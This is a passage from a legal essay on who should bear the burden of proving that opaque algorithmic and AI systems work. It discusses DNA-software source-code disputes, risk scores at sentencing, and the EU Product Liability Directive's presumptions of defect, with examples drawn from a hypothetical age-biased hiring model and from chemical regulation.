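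Bellin would abandon Rule 707 and extend the hearsay rule to AI. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee doubts that hearsay fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. But the rule already has many exceptions that admit statements without cross-examination, usually because something else suggests they are reliable, so this objection doesn't seem decisive.

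### TrueAllele and its source code

A party can persuade a judge that its software is reliable without letting the other side examine it. Defendants have often objected to this in cases involving TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples.

DNA from a gun or a door handle often comes from several people in unequal amounts. TrueAllele compares a suspect's profile with the mixture and reports a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed, divided by the probability if an unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. It doesn't mean the odds of guilt are 1,000 to one, because those also depend on the other evidence.

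In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a murder defendant in California sought the source code of TrueAllele to contest the program's reliability. The trial judge ordered disclosure, but the Court of Appeal set the order aside. As Cen and colleagues recount, the court thought the defence expert's own declaration showed that she understood the method, which patents and articles also described. It considered the existing expert testimony and peer-reviewed validation studies enough to assess the program's reliability. Most of that evidence came from Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

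In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the code. It noted that Perlin, the developer, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies that the prosecution relied on, and that the seventh acknowledged his professional involvement. The prosecution was using the developer's evidence to deny the defence what it needed to rebut that evidence. Under *Pickett*, a defendant must still show a particular need for the code, and the court can limit who sees it through a protective order.

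The two courts disagreed about whether a description of the method is a good enough substitute for the program. The admissibility standard doesn't explain their different results, because both applied versions of *Frye*.

Pickett's lawyers could point to an example that didn't exist when *Chubbs* was decided. The New York City medical examiner's program, FST, used the same general method as TrueAllele, and a federal judge ordered production of its code in 2016. An audit found that FST left out weakly informative loci (these programs use loci, or locations on the genome, where people tend to differ). According to Cen and co-authors, neither the methodology nor the documentation revealed this design choice, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

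Omitting weak loci can change the result, because these programs multiply together the likelihood ratios from separate loci. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 loci give a combined ratio of 1,000 and three weak ones each give 0.8, which points slightly away from the suspect. The full result is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 512. A program that omits the weak loci reports 1,000, nearly twice as much. If the weak loci had pointed slightly towards the suspect, omitting them would have understated the ratio.

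*Pickett* is unusual. Cen, Ismael and Zheng surveyed all 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties contested access to the source code, and found that courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. The pattern held across different evidentiary standards. It suggests that the duty to show reliability is easier to meet in practice than it sounds, although some defendants may have made weak requests that the courts were right to refuse. The prosecution can meet the duty with the developer's own papers, and the defendant then has to justify looking any further. The defence in *Pickett* could cite the flaw in FST only because an earlier court had ordered the release of FST's code, and a defendant who is the first to question a program has no such example.

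### Whether validation studies can stand in for code

The case for relying on validation is stronger than critics of *Chubbs* tend to allow. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they could see its effects. A study using mixtures from known contributors can measure how often a DNA program is wrong, which is what a defendant most needs to know. Reading the code can't measure that, and a reviewer may find dozens of untidy lines that never affect a result but miss the line that does. Source code reveals even less about a learned model, because the model's behaviour depends largely on its weights. Judge Richard Sullivan, a member of the evidence committee, made a similar point in 2024 in remarks quoted in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. He thought the technology was reaching a point where no witness could explain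 how the machine learns, but added that this "doesn't mean it's not reliable".

Those who hold this view argue that a validation study covers only some conditions. Cen and colleagues note that a model's performance can vary significantly when new data differ from the data used to test it. A study on fresh samples from two people is poor evidence about a degraded sample from four. Published descriptions of the method don't solve this problem, because they may omit thresholds and data-processing choices. Another problem is that the developer writes the studies, and so chooses which samples to test and what to publish.

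An ordinary validation study can also miss an error like FST's. Such a study might check that true contributors get high ratios and other people get low ones, and a program that reports 1,000 where the right answer is 512 would pass that check.

A more demanding test checks whether a program's ratios are accurate. If they are, people who did not contribute to a sample should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in every 1,000 comparisons on average. A study with 100,000 such comparisons could check this reasonably well. But DNA programs sometimes report ratios in the billions, and checking those directly would take many billions of comparisons. Confidence in ratios that large therefore has to come partly from confidence in the program's assumptions and in the code that implements them.

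Validation studies can probably replace access to the code if the people who did them were independent of the developer, tested the version used in the case on samples like the one in dispute, and used a measure that would reveal the suspected error. The evidence in *Chubbs* mostly failed the independence requirement. If the studies don't meet these conditions, the defendant has a good reason to see the code, or at least to run the program on samples the defence chooses. The applicant would usually learn more from running the hiring model than from reading its source code. Cen and her co-authors argue that one kind of access can often replace another, and propose a three-part test for courts deciding which to order.

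### A risk score at sentencing

Courts also use algorithmic scores in proceedings where the ordinary rules of evidence mostly don't apply, such as sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He argued that using the scores violated due process because the developer would not reveal how the program calculated them.

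The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). According to Cen and colleagues, the court reasoned that Loomis could see and challenge the scores and review the inputs, which came from his criminal history and his answers to a questionnaire. It added that earlier validation studies had found the program reasonably accurate. But it ordered that future reports containing COMPAS scores carry a written warning that the program is proprietary, that its scores rest on group data, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers need to keep adjusting it as populations change. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

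Reviewing the inputs would let a defendant correct a wrong conviction date, but it wouldn't show whether the program gives some answer too much weight. Cen's group point out that it also wouldn't reveal a mismatch between the defendant and the population used to build the program.

The warning is also an odd remedy, because a judge who reads that nobody has validated the program on the state's population may still consider the score. At a trial under Rule 702, the missing validation would be a reason to exclude the score. Under Wisconsin precedent, a defendant who says that a sentence rests on inaccurate information must show that the information was inaccurate and that the judge relied on it. Loomis therefore had the burden of proof, even though the state had introduced the score.

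The court did find that other factors independently supported the sentence, so the score was not decisive. That limits the harm to Loomis, but it also makes it harder to justify including the score in the report.

### Public authorities that rely on software

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the court took a stricter view of what a public body owes the people it scores. The district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts. The software company SAS, which makes EVAAS, treated the algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district admitted it did not verify or audit the scores. The teachers' expert had much better access to the code than any individual teacher would get, but still couldn't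 reproduce the scores.

The federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He noted that anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong. The program calculated the teachers' scores together, so correcting one could change others, and the district was reluctant to pay for a new analysis. The teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, although their jobs could depend on them.

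Judge Smith faulted the district for relying on scores that the teachers could not check. He did not find that any score was wrong, and he rejected the teachers' separate argument that using the scores was irrational. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. SAS could therefore keep its code secret, but the district might have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to end a teacher's contract while the teacher could not verify them.

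This approach avoids much of the argument over source code, because the public body must either explain the software or stop using it. The disadvantage is that it may abandon a useful program. No court decided whether EVAAS was better than head teachers' impressions at identifying weak teachers. If it was, pupils lost something when the district stopped using it.

The highest Dutch administrative court addressed a similar imbalance in 2017, in a case about permits for farms near protected nature sites. The authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm would deposit on sensitive habitats, and environmental groups challenged permits based on its results. The court observed that people affected by a partly automated decision may be unable to check how the authority reached it, which puts them at a disadvantage in a dispute. It required the government to publish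 the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and on its own initiative. They had to be accessible enough for people to decide whether to object and for a court to review the decision.

That duty applies earlier than the one in *Pickett*. An objector doesn't have to show a particular need for the information, because the authority should already have published it. The ruling is less demanding in one respect, since it covers choices, data and assumptions but doesn't expressly require source code. A faulty line of code could go undetected despite this kind of disclosure, as FST's omission did after its method was published, unless objectors can also run the program and compare its results with their own.

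Openness about a calculation doesn't settle whether an authority may lawfully rely on it. In 2019 the same court struck down the wider Dutch nitrogen programme because it had allowed permits based on future improvements to nature that were not yet certain, not because AERIUS had miscalculated.

The Houston and AERIUS rulings both depend on duties that public bodies owe. A private employer owes a rejected applicant no constitutional due process, so it could keep using the hiring model even if neither the employer nor the applicant could check a score. The applicant's closest equivalent protection is the requirement in disparate impact law that the employer show the model is job-related, which applies only after the applicant has proved a disparity.

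## The view that the burden should move when a system is too opaque to challenge

The duty to show that a system works applies when someone relies on its output in a legal proceeding. It is little use to a person who sues because a private company's system injured or rejected them, since that person still has to prove the claim. Some courts, legislators and scholars would move the burden to the developer partway through such a case. In the hiring case, their argument has four steps:

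1. The applicant shows something suspicious, such as a gap between the rates at which the model shortlists older and younger people.
2. The applicant can't find out what causes the gap, because the cause lies inside a system that the applicant can't examine or can't understand.
3. The vendor can find out, or could have built a system that would let it find out.
4. The party better able to settle a question should have to settle it, so the vendor loses unless it shows that the model doesn't use age.

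The parents in *Schaffer* failed at the second step, because they already had access to the school's evidence.

The third step depends on why the system is opaque. A vendor that keeps a simple formula secret can explain it, but a vendor with a large neural network may not understand the model either. Older legal rules for moving the burden mostly dealt with secrecy or lost evidence, and newer ones also cover complexity.

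### Accidents that count as evidence

Courts have long accepted some accidents as evidence of negligence, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window onto a man walking past, who could not say how it had happened. The court thought that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, and left it to the dealer to show otherwise. American courts generally ask whether the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence and whether the defendant controlled its cause. In most states the doctrine only permits the jury to infer negligence, so the claimant still has the burden of persuasion.

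California's Supreme Court came closer to moving the burden in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say which of the doctors and nurses was to blame, so the court called on everyone who had charge of him to explain.

Judge Selna, in *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013), applied similar reasoning to software, although the claim was for a defective product rather than negligence. In April 2009 Ida Starr St. John stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school in Georgia. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car accelerated by itself and went faster as she braked. It ended up against a brick column at the school gymnasium. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal.

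Her estate's experts could not identify a software fault that would open the throttle from idle. But they had evidence that the code was complex and departed from a coding standard that two other large carmakers used. They said bugs could corrupt the car's memory, which could stop one of the running programs and freeze the throttle setting. The software kept no record of its own failures, so a failure of this kind would have left no trace.

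Selna let the design-defect claim go to a jury. Georgia courts already accepted circumstantial evidence where a defect had destroyed the evidence of itself, as when a tyre bursts and destroys the flawed section. He predicted that they would extend this to software rather than make the estate "trace the untraceable". An empty log would have supported Toyota if the Camry had logged its failures, but it had not, so he reasoned that the absence of an identified fault was "merely inconclusive".

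The ruling did not require Toyota to prove that its software was sound, and the estate kept the burden of persuasion. The inference also had a gap, because a frozen throttle setting doesn't explain how the throttle first opened. Drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, and NASA engineers who had studied Toyota's electronics for the US road-safety regulator reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause, though they added that this did not prove there was none. Claims Journal (2013) reported that Toyota had never recalled St. John's model for unintended acceleration, and that it settled owners' economic claims over other recalls for about $1.6 billion. Later in October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard similar software evidence about another 2005 Camry in *Bookout v. Toyota* and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury considered punitive damages.

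This reasoning works for cars because a car that accelerates while the driver is braking has obviously malfunctioned. A rejected job application doesn't show a malfunction, since a hiring model that works perfectly still rejects most applicants. Hacker (2022), a law professor, bases a liability proposal on this difference. He would reserve truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. Models that unavoidably harm some people by ranking and rejecting them, such as credit scoring models, might face only rebuttable presumptions. A person who challenges a scoring model therefore needs stronger evidence of a fault than the bad result itself, and in practice that evidence is usually statistical.

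### A pay system nobody could read

In *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss* (1989), usually called *Danfoss*, the European Court of Justice accepted a statistic as enough to move the burden of proof to the employer. The Danish company Danfoss added individual supplements to basic pay for mobility, training and length of service, among other things. A union acting for two female employees showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average. It argued that it could not be expected to show more, because the way the company applied the supplements left women unable to work out why a man doing the same work earned more.

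The court agreed. If a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its pay practice isn't discriminatory. The court reasoned that such an employee can show only an average difference, so requiring more would leave her without effective legal protection.

The employer can answer by justifying each criterion separately. It may reward training, or mobility in the sense of willingness to work varying hours in varying places, if it shows that these matter for the employee's specific tasks. But if "mobility" meant the quality of a person's work, and women systematically got less for it, the employer could not justify the criterion, because the court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. Length of service needed no special justification,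 since experience generally helps people do their jobs better. In *Cadman*, the European Court of Justice (2006) qualified that last point. An employer may have to justify rewarding service if a worker raises serious doubts about whether longer service improves performance in the job.

*Danfoss* is the best precedent for this view, with two reservations. First, the burden moved because there was a pay gap as well as secrecy, and secrecy alone would not have moved it. In *Enderby*, a later equal-pay case, the European Court of Justice treated the burden as the worker's in principle. Second, the employer in *Danfoss* knew, or could easily find out, why it paid each supplement. The ruling therefore gives stronger support for moving the burden to a vendor that refuses to explain its model than to one that is unable to.

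EU legislation has since generalised the approach. Under Article 10 of the Employment Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume age discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none. The applicant doesn't have to show that the hiring process was opaque.

### Disparate impact in the United States

American disparate-impact law also shifts a burden, but only the burden of justification. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, sex, religion and national origin, the plaintiff must first prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then justify the practice, but it never has to disprove the disparity.

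Many plaintiffs used to lose because they couldn't identify the employment practice that caused a disparity. If an employer combines test scores, interviews and a manager's impressions, a plaintiff may be able to show that the process as a whole disadvantages women without knowing which part is responsible. Since 1991, federal law has allowed a plaintiff who shows that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis" to treat the whole process as one practice, which the employer must then justify. This is the closest American employment law comes to a rule about opacity. But the plaintiff still has to prove that the elements can't be separated, which may require evidence that only the employer has.

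The 58-year-old applicant can't use that exception, because Congress added it to Title VII but not to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. An age plaintiff has to isolate a specific practice. The employer then has the burden of persuading the court that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity. Applicants in some parts of the country can't bring the claim at all, because, as HR Dive notes, the full federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits have held that the Act's disparate-impact protection doesn't extend to them. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing *Mobley*, held in March 2026 that applicants are covered.

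Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that an algorithm makes the plaintiff's task easier. The class action in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011) failed because thousands of managers had made decisions in their own ways, and the plaintiffs could not identify a common practice. A single model applied to everyone is almost by definition a particular practice, and an expert can rerun it with altered inputs, which nobody can do with a manager. Even a language model that answers slightly differently each time shows stable patterns across many answers. Kim and Eisler cite a study that had well-known models evaluate about 361,000 résumés and found consistent racial and gender disparities.

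The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* takes nearly the opposite view of the technology, claiming that opacity makes it "impossible to detect" whether a model uses protected characteristics. That is too strong, because paired tests can detect dependence from outside. But it describes fairly well the position of someone who can't run those tests, and Kim and Eisler accept that plaintiffs lack the data they need. Kim and Eisler also assume there is only one model when they claim that a model is a single practice. Workday says its tools differ from customer to customer, and if that is right, the *Mobley* applicants are partly in the same position as the *Dukes* plaintiffs.

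The federal government will not bring many of these cases for now. Kim and Eisler report that the Justice Department questioned in a June 2026 opinion whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional, and that the administration indicated it would stop pursuing such claims. A later administration can reverse that, and the opinion doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

### An injury claim under the EU Product Liability Directive

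The most detailed law on this subject is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must prove that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date, so no court has yet decided a case under it. It also covers an older AI system if an update or the system's own continued learning substantially modifies it after that date.

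Suppose a German woman with diabetes uses an insulin pump whose neural network sets each dose from glucose sensor readings. One night it delivers six times her usual dose and she has a seizure. Under Article 10(1), she must prove the injury, a defect in the pump and a causal link between them. She can easily prove the injury, but the defect is harder to prove because the network might have malfunctioned or might have responded correctly to a false reading from a sensor that had slipped.

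**Disclosure (Article 9).** She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The hospital's records and the dose history on her phone should be enough. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also order the manufacturer to create documents by compiling information it holds, and to present technical material in an understandable way. It can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. The manufacturer can ask for disclosure too, perhaps of her records of meals and sensor changes.

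**Presumptions of defect (Article 10(2)).** The court must presume that the pump was defective in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose what it should. This turns the adverse inference that many courts may draw from withheld evidence into one that they must draw.
- The claimant shows that the pump breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A product that lacks legally required logging counts, so a manufacturer in Toyota's position could face a presumption of defect if the law had required it to record failures.
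- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The Directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An overdose that a slipped sensor might explain is probably not obvious enough.

Under Article 10(3), the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the claimant establishes the defect and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from it. A seizure is a typical result of too much insulin, so most of the dispute is about the defect.

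Suppose the manufacturer discloses everything, including the weights, and complies with every safety rule. The claimant's expert reruns the night's inputs and gets the same overdose, but can't tell whether the network misread good data or reacted properly to bad data. Under Article 10(4), the court must still presume a defect if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect is likely. She has to argue that these difficulties exist, but she doesn't have to prove them or explain how the network's characteristics cause them. To show that a defect is likely, she might offer two reports of similar overdoses from other users and a finger-prick test from that evening that matched the sensor reading.

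**Rebuttal (Articles 10(5) and 11).** The manufacturer can dispute any of this, including how difficult the case is. For example, it might use the sensor's temperature record to prove that the sensor had come loose. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for neural networks, because a developer may be able to say truthfully that nobody knew how to find the fault. The Directive's preamble, however, would keep manufacturers liable for harm when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. Member states may also restrict the defence for particular kinds of product.

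### How likely is "likely"?

Recital 48 of the preamble explains the excessive-difficulty rule. One example it gives of complexity is a causal link that "would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system". It also describes the rule as "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof".

Under Article 10(4), the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely. The usual national standard "often calls for a high degree of probability", according to the recital, and the rule lowers it for claimants who can't realistically meet it. A German judge, for example, must normally be fully convinced of a disputed fact. If the judge in the pump case thinks a defect is 60 per cent likely, the woman loses under the ordinary rule but gets the presumption under Article 10(4). If the burden were reversed, the manufacturer would have to disprove the defect even if she had shown nothing.

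That description fits how the claim begins better than how it might end. The Directive gives the manufacturer a right to rebut the presumption but doesn't state how convincing the rebuttal must be. German procedural law lets a party defeat a statutory presumption by proving the opposite. If courts apply that rule here, the manufacturer must prove that the pump was not defective, and it would lose whenever the evidence left the judge undecided. The burden of persuasion would then move to the manufacturer once the claimant had shown that a defect is likely, much as it does under North Dakota's rule on presumptions.

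The Directive doesn't define "likely". The natural reading is "more likely than not", but that is already the ordinary civil standard in Ireland, so an Irish claimant who showed that a defect was more likely than not would win without a presumption. For Article 10(4) to help Irish claimants establish a defect, "likely" has to mean less than 50 per cent, perhaps a serious possibility. But that would be generous in Germany, where a manufacturer might have to prove the absence of a defect that the judge thought only 40 per cent likely. The Court of Justice will probably have to choose a single meaning, since the Directive aims for the same level of protection in every member state.

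None of this helps the rejected job applicant, because under Recital 24 discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss do not by themselves create liability.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, and gave discrimination by AI in recruitment as an example of a claim it would make easier to pursue.

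It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused. Its main presumption was that the defendant's breach had caused the system's output. To benefit from it, the claimant had to prove that the defendant had broken a relevant duty, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. In the hiring case, the applicant might have had to prove that the vendor neglected a duty to check its training data for bias. The court would then have presumed that this neglect led to the low score, unless the vendor showed otherwise. This would have helped an applicant who could not show how the model worked internally, but only if they had already proved fault.

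The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and formally did so later that year. Critics had called the proposal premature, or unnecessary alongside the EU's AI Act and the new product rules, and the Commission was trying to reduce regulation generally. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. Because no court ever applied the presumption, the proposal's failure is better evidence about the politics of AI regulation in 2025 than about whether the presumption would have worked.

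### Presuming that AI has malfunctioned

Two American law scholars, Hiller and Sewell, proposed a broader presumption in 2025, which judges could adopt without new legislation. A court would presume that an AI system had malfunctioned if three conditions held:

- it is an advanced AI system
- it is opaque
- someone used it to make consequential decisions about individuals

The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining the system's decisions. Hiller and Sewell argue that courts have always used presumptions to act on common sense and probability, and that advanced AI is biased and opaque often enough to justify this one. They derive a second presumption, of disparate impact, from the first and apply both to a current employment case.

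The hiring model would easily meet all three conditions. The applicant could then get past the early stages of a case without statistics or paired tests, and the vendor would have to show that the model treats age groups alike or explain why it doesn't.

*Mobley* shows what the presumption might change. Chang (2026) reports that the original complaint, filed in February 2023, named no employer. Judge Lin dismissed it in January 2024 with permission to amend. In July 2024 she rejected the intentional-discrimination claims but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In March 2026, according to HR Dive, she dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because it contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated. The plaintiffs then added the allegations about employment gaps, medical leave and similar signs of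 illness. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she let the disability claim proceed in June, along with claims under California law.

The plaintiffs got past this stage with a plausible account of a proxy, without seeing inside the software. They still have to prove a disparity, and they can't get much of the evidence they asked for. Workday denies the claims. It told reporters that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its tools rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Under Hiller and Sewell's presumption, that statement would not be enough. Workday would probably have to put its testing into evidence, which would mean giving up the privilege that currently keeps its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. It could still dispute the third condition, because it maintains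 that its tools don't make hiring decisions.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes a narrower rule for negligence claims against developers of general-purpose models. If a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This is much closer to *res ipsa loquitur*, because the behaviour itself has to be alarming. The rule would cover a chatbot that took a user's savings without permission, but not a low score from a hiring model.

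Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that malfunction rules can penalise safety work. American product law has tended to define a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. Developers write safety goals in absolute terms, such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction, however carefully they designed the system. Geistfeld calls this "a perfection tax". He would instead ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, given an adequate warning. Under his test, an injury caused by AI is not necessarily a malfunction. The test seems right for injuries, and the EU Directive's test of defect is similar, although under the Directive a warning can't make a defective product safe. Geistfeld's test is harder to apply to a hiring model, because applicants have no settled expectation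 of how often a fair model would reject them.

### Whether opacity is evidence of fault

The obvious objection to Hiller and Sewell's presumption is that a fair model can be just as opaque as an unfair one. If so, learning that a model is opaque shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely it is to use age.

Suppose, for illustration, that employers use 1,000 opaque hiring models, 100 of which use age. A presumption based on opacity alone would apply to all 1,000. If nine in ten vendors of the 900 models that don't use age rebut it, and one in ten vendors of the age-using models wrongly does so too, then 90 vendors of each kind lose, and half of those who lose have done nothing wrong.

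Now suppose the presumption applies only if the challenger first shows a gap in shortlisting rates, and that 80 of the age-using models and 180 of the other 900 have one. If vendors rebut the presumption at the same rates as before, 72 vendors of age-using models and 18 other vendors lose, so four in five of the losing vendors have models that do use age.

The objection therefore defeats a presumption triggered by opacity alone, but not the rules in *Danfoss* and Article 10(4). Those rules require some evidence, either a pay gap or a likely defect, and use opacity only as a reason not to demand more. Hiller and Sewell could reply that far more than a tenth of advanced systems are biased. If nine in ten were, a presumption based on opacity alone would usually be right. But advanced systems vary widely, and a court would need good evidence for such a high rate before presuming that a vendor's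 untested model was biased.

The presumption's accuracy also depends heavily on rebuttal. Only 80 of the 260 models with a gap use age, so before the vendors respond, the presumption is wrong about more than two thirds of them. If vendors of sound models could rebut it only half the time, 90 of them would lose alongside the 72, and the presumption would still be wrong more often than right.

### Whether developers can rebut what they cannot explain

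Developers object that a presumption that shifts the burden to them would penalize the use of neural networks. If a vendor's own engineers don't know how the model reaches its scores, they can't explain those scores to a court.

How serious this is depends on what the court presumes. If it presumes that the model's scores depend on graduation year, the vendor can respond with tests, without examining the model's internals. It could test many thousands of paired applications, or show that the gap between age groups comes from a preference for recent software certificates and stays the same when every date is removed from the applications. It might then have to justify the preference, as Danfoss had to justify its supplements, but that justification would concern the job, not the network. If the court instead presumes that some part of the network estimates age and feeds it into the score,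 the vendor may be unable to rebut the presumption, because more than one account of a network's internals can fit the same evidence. A fair presumption should therefore be about what the scores depend on or how they differ between groups, not about the mechanism that produces them.

Developers also influence how much they can later prove. They can keep logs, save old versions of a model, record test results and, for some tasks, use a simpler model. One of the estate's experts described the Camry software's failure to record its own faults as a conscious design choice. Kim and Eisler think disparate-impact law already puts pressure on firms here, because an employer must defend the specific model it used, and this burden is heavier if the employer can't explain the model. Ramakrishnan, though, expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks,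 since what they find may help a plaintiff. A presumption could partly offset this, because a developer with no test results would have nothing to rebut it with.

The objection is strongest when the defendant didn't build the model. A small employer that licenses a hiring tool may not have the model's weights or test data, or a contractual right to them, so it can hardly explain a score better than the applicant can. The EU Directive largely avoids this problem by directing claims at manufacturers. American employment law applies mainly to employers, so the agency theory in *Mobley* matters a great deal to this view. Without that theory, the burden could move only to employers, who often can't meet it.

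## The view that developers must prove their claims before release

Under the views described so far, a court examines what a system does only after somebody has been rejected, injured or prosecuted. A regulator can examine it before release. Under a rule of prior proof, the hiring model would stay off the market if the evidence left the regulator undecided about whether it uses age.

Lawmakers have applied versions of this rule to chemicals for about fifty years and have also tried nearly the opposite rule, so there is some evidence of the effects of both.

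### Chemicals and pesticides

The central provision of REACH, the European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it. Companies must submit more information for larger quantities, including a chemical safety report at ten tonnes and longer, more expensive toxicity studies above that.

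Registration mostly imposes a burden of production. At that stage, the agency checks that a dossier is complete, but not that its science is sound. It examines only a sample in depth, originally at least 5 per cent of dossiers and now 20 per cent. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the dossiers they reviewed for high-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements, and those chemicals were already on sale.

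REACH places a burden of persuasion on companies only for listed substances of very high concern, such as some carcinogens. To keep using one, a company must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Authorities that want to restrict any other registered substance must show that it poses an unacceptable risk.

US pesticide law is stricter. With few exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. The applicant must supply studies showing that the product works without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The agency weighs economic and social benefits against the risks, so the applicant doesn't have to prove the product harmless. If the agency later moves to cancel a registration, it must present evidence of a risk, but the company then has the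 burden of persuasion. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court relied on that division of the burden when it upheld the suspension of most uses of two insecticides suspected of causing cancer.

The company also pays for the studies, which is a weakness. In the 1970s federal investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which did a large share of American toxicity testing, had been fabricating results. A jury convicted three of its former officials in 1983. Agencies kept company-funded testing but wrote rules for running tests and keeping records, and began inspecting the laboratories.

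### When the regulator had to prove the risk

For most other industrial chemicals, Congress left the burden with the regulator. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed about 62,000 substances already in use to stay on the market without review. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before production but didn't have to test it first. If the EPA took no action within that period, production could begin. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15 per cent of these notices contained health or safety test data.

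The agency could order tests, but generally only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. It often needed evidence of a risk before it could order the tests that would provide such evidence. The sub-postmasters had the same problem when they tried to get Horizon's error logs.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how heavy the agency's burden was. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule banning most asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives, depending on how it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court set aside most of the ban.

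Nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer. But the Act required the agency to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The court interpreted this to mean that the agency had to consider alternatives to a ban, starting with the mildest, and estimate the costs and benefits of each. The court also faulted the agency for not assessing the dangers of likely substitutes. It calculated that the ban on asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved.

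The point about substitutes was fair, because a ban on asbestos brakes could cause deaths if the replacements stopped cars less well. Even so, the agency did not complete another restriction on an existing chemical under that provision before Congress amended it 25 years later. The case suggests that what a party must prove can matter as much as who must prove it. A regulator might easily show that a hiring model depends on graduation year and still lose if it also had to show that no measure milder than withdrawing the model would work.

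The 2016 reform, the Lautenberg Act, removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The agency now decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, though cost still matters when it chooses a remedy. It can order tests without finding a risk, and companies can't start producing a new chemical until the agency has made a decision about its safety. For chemicals already in use, the agency still has to establish the risk. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

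### Why a firm might prefer not to know

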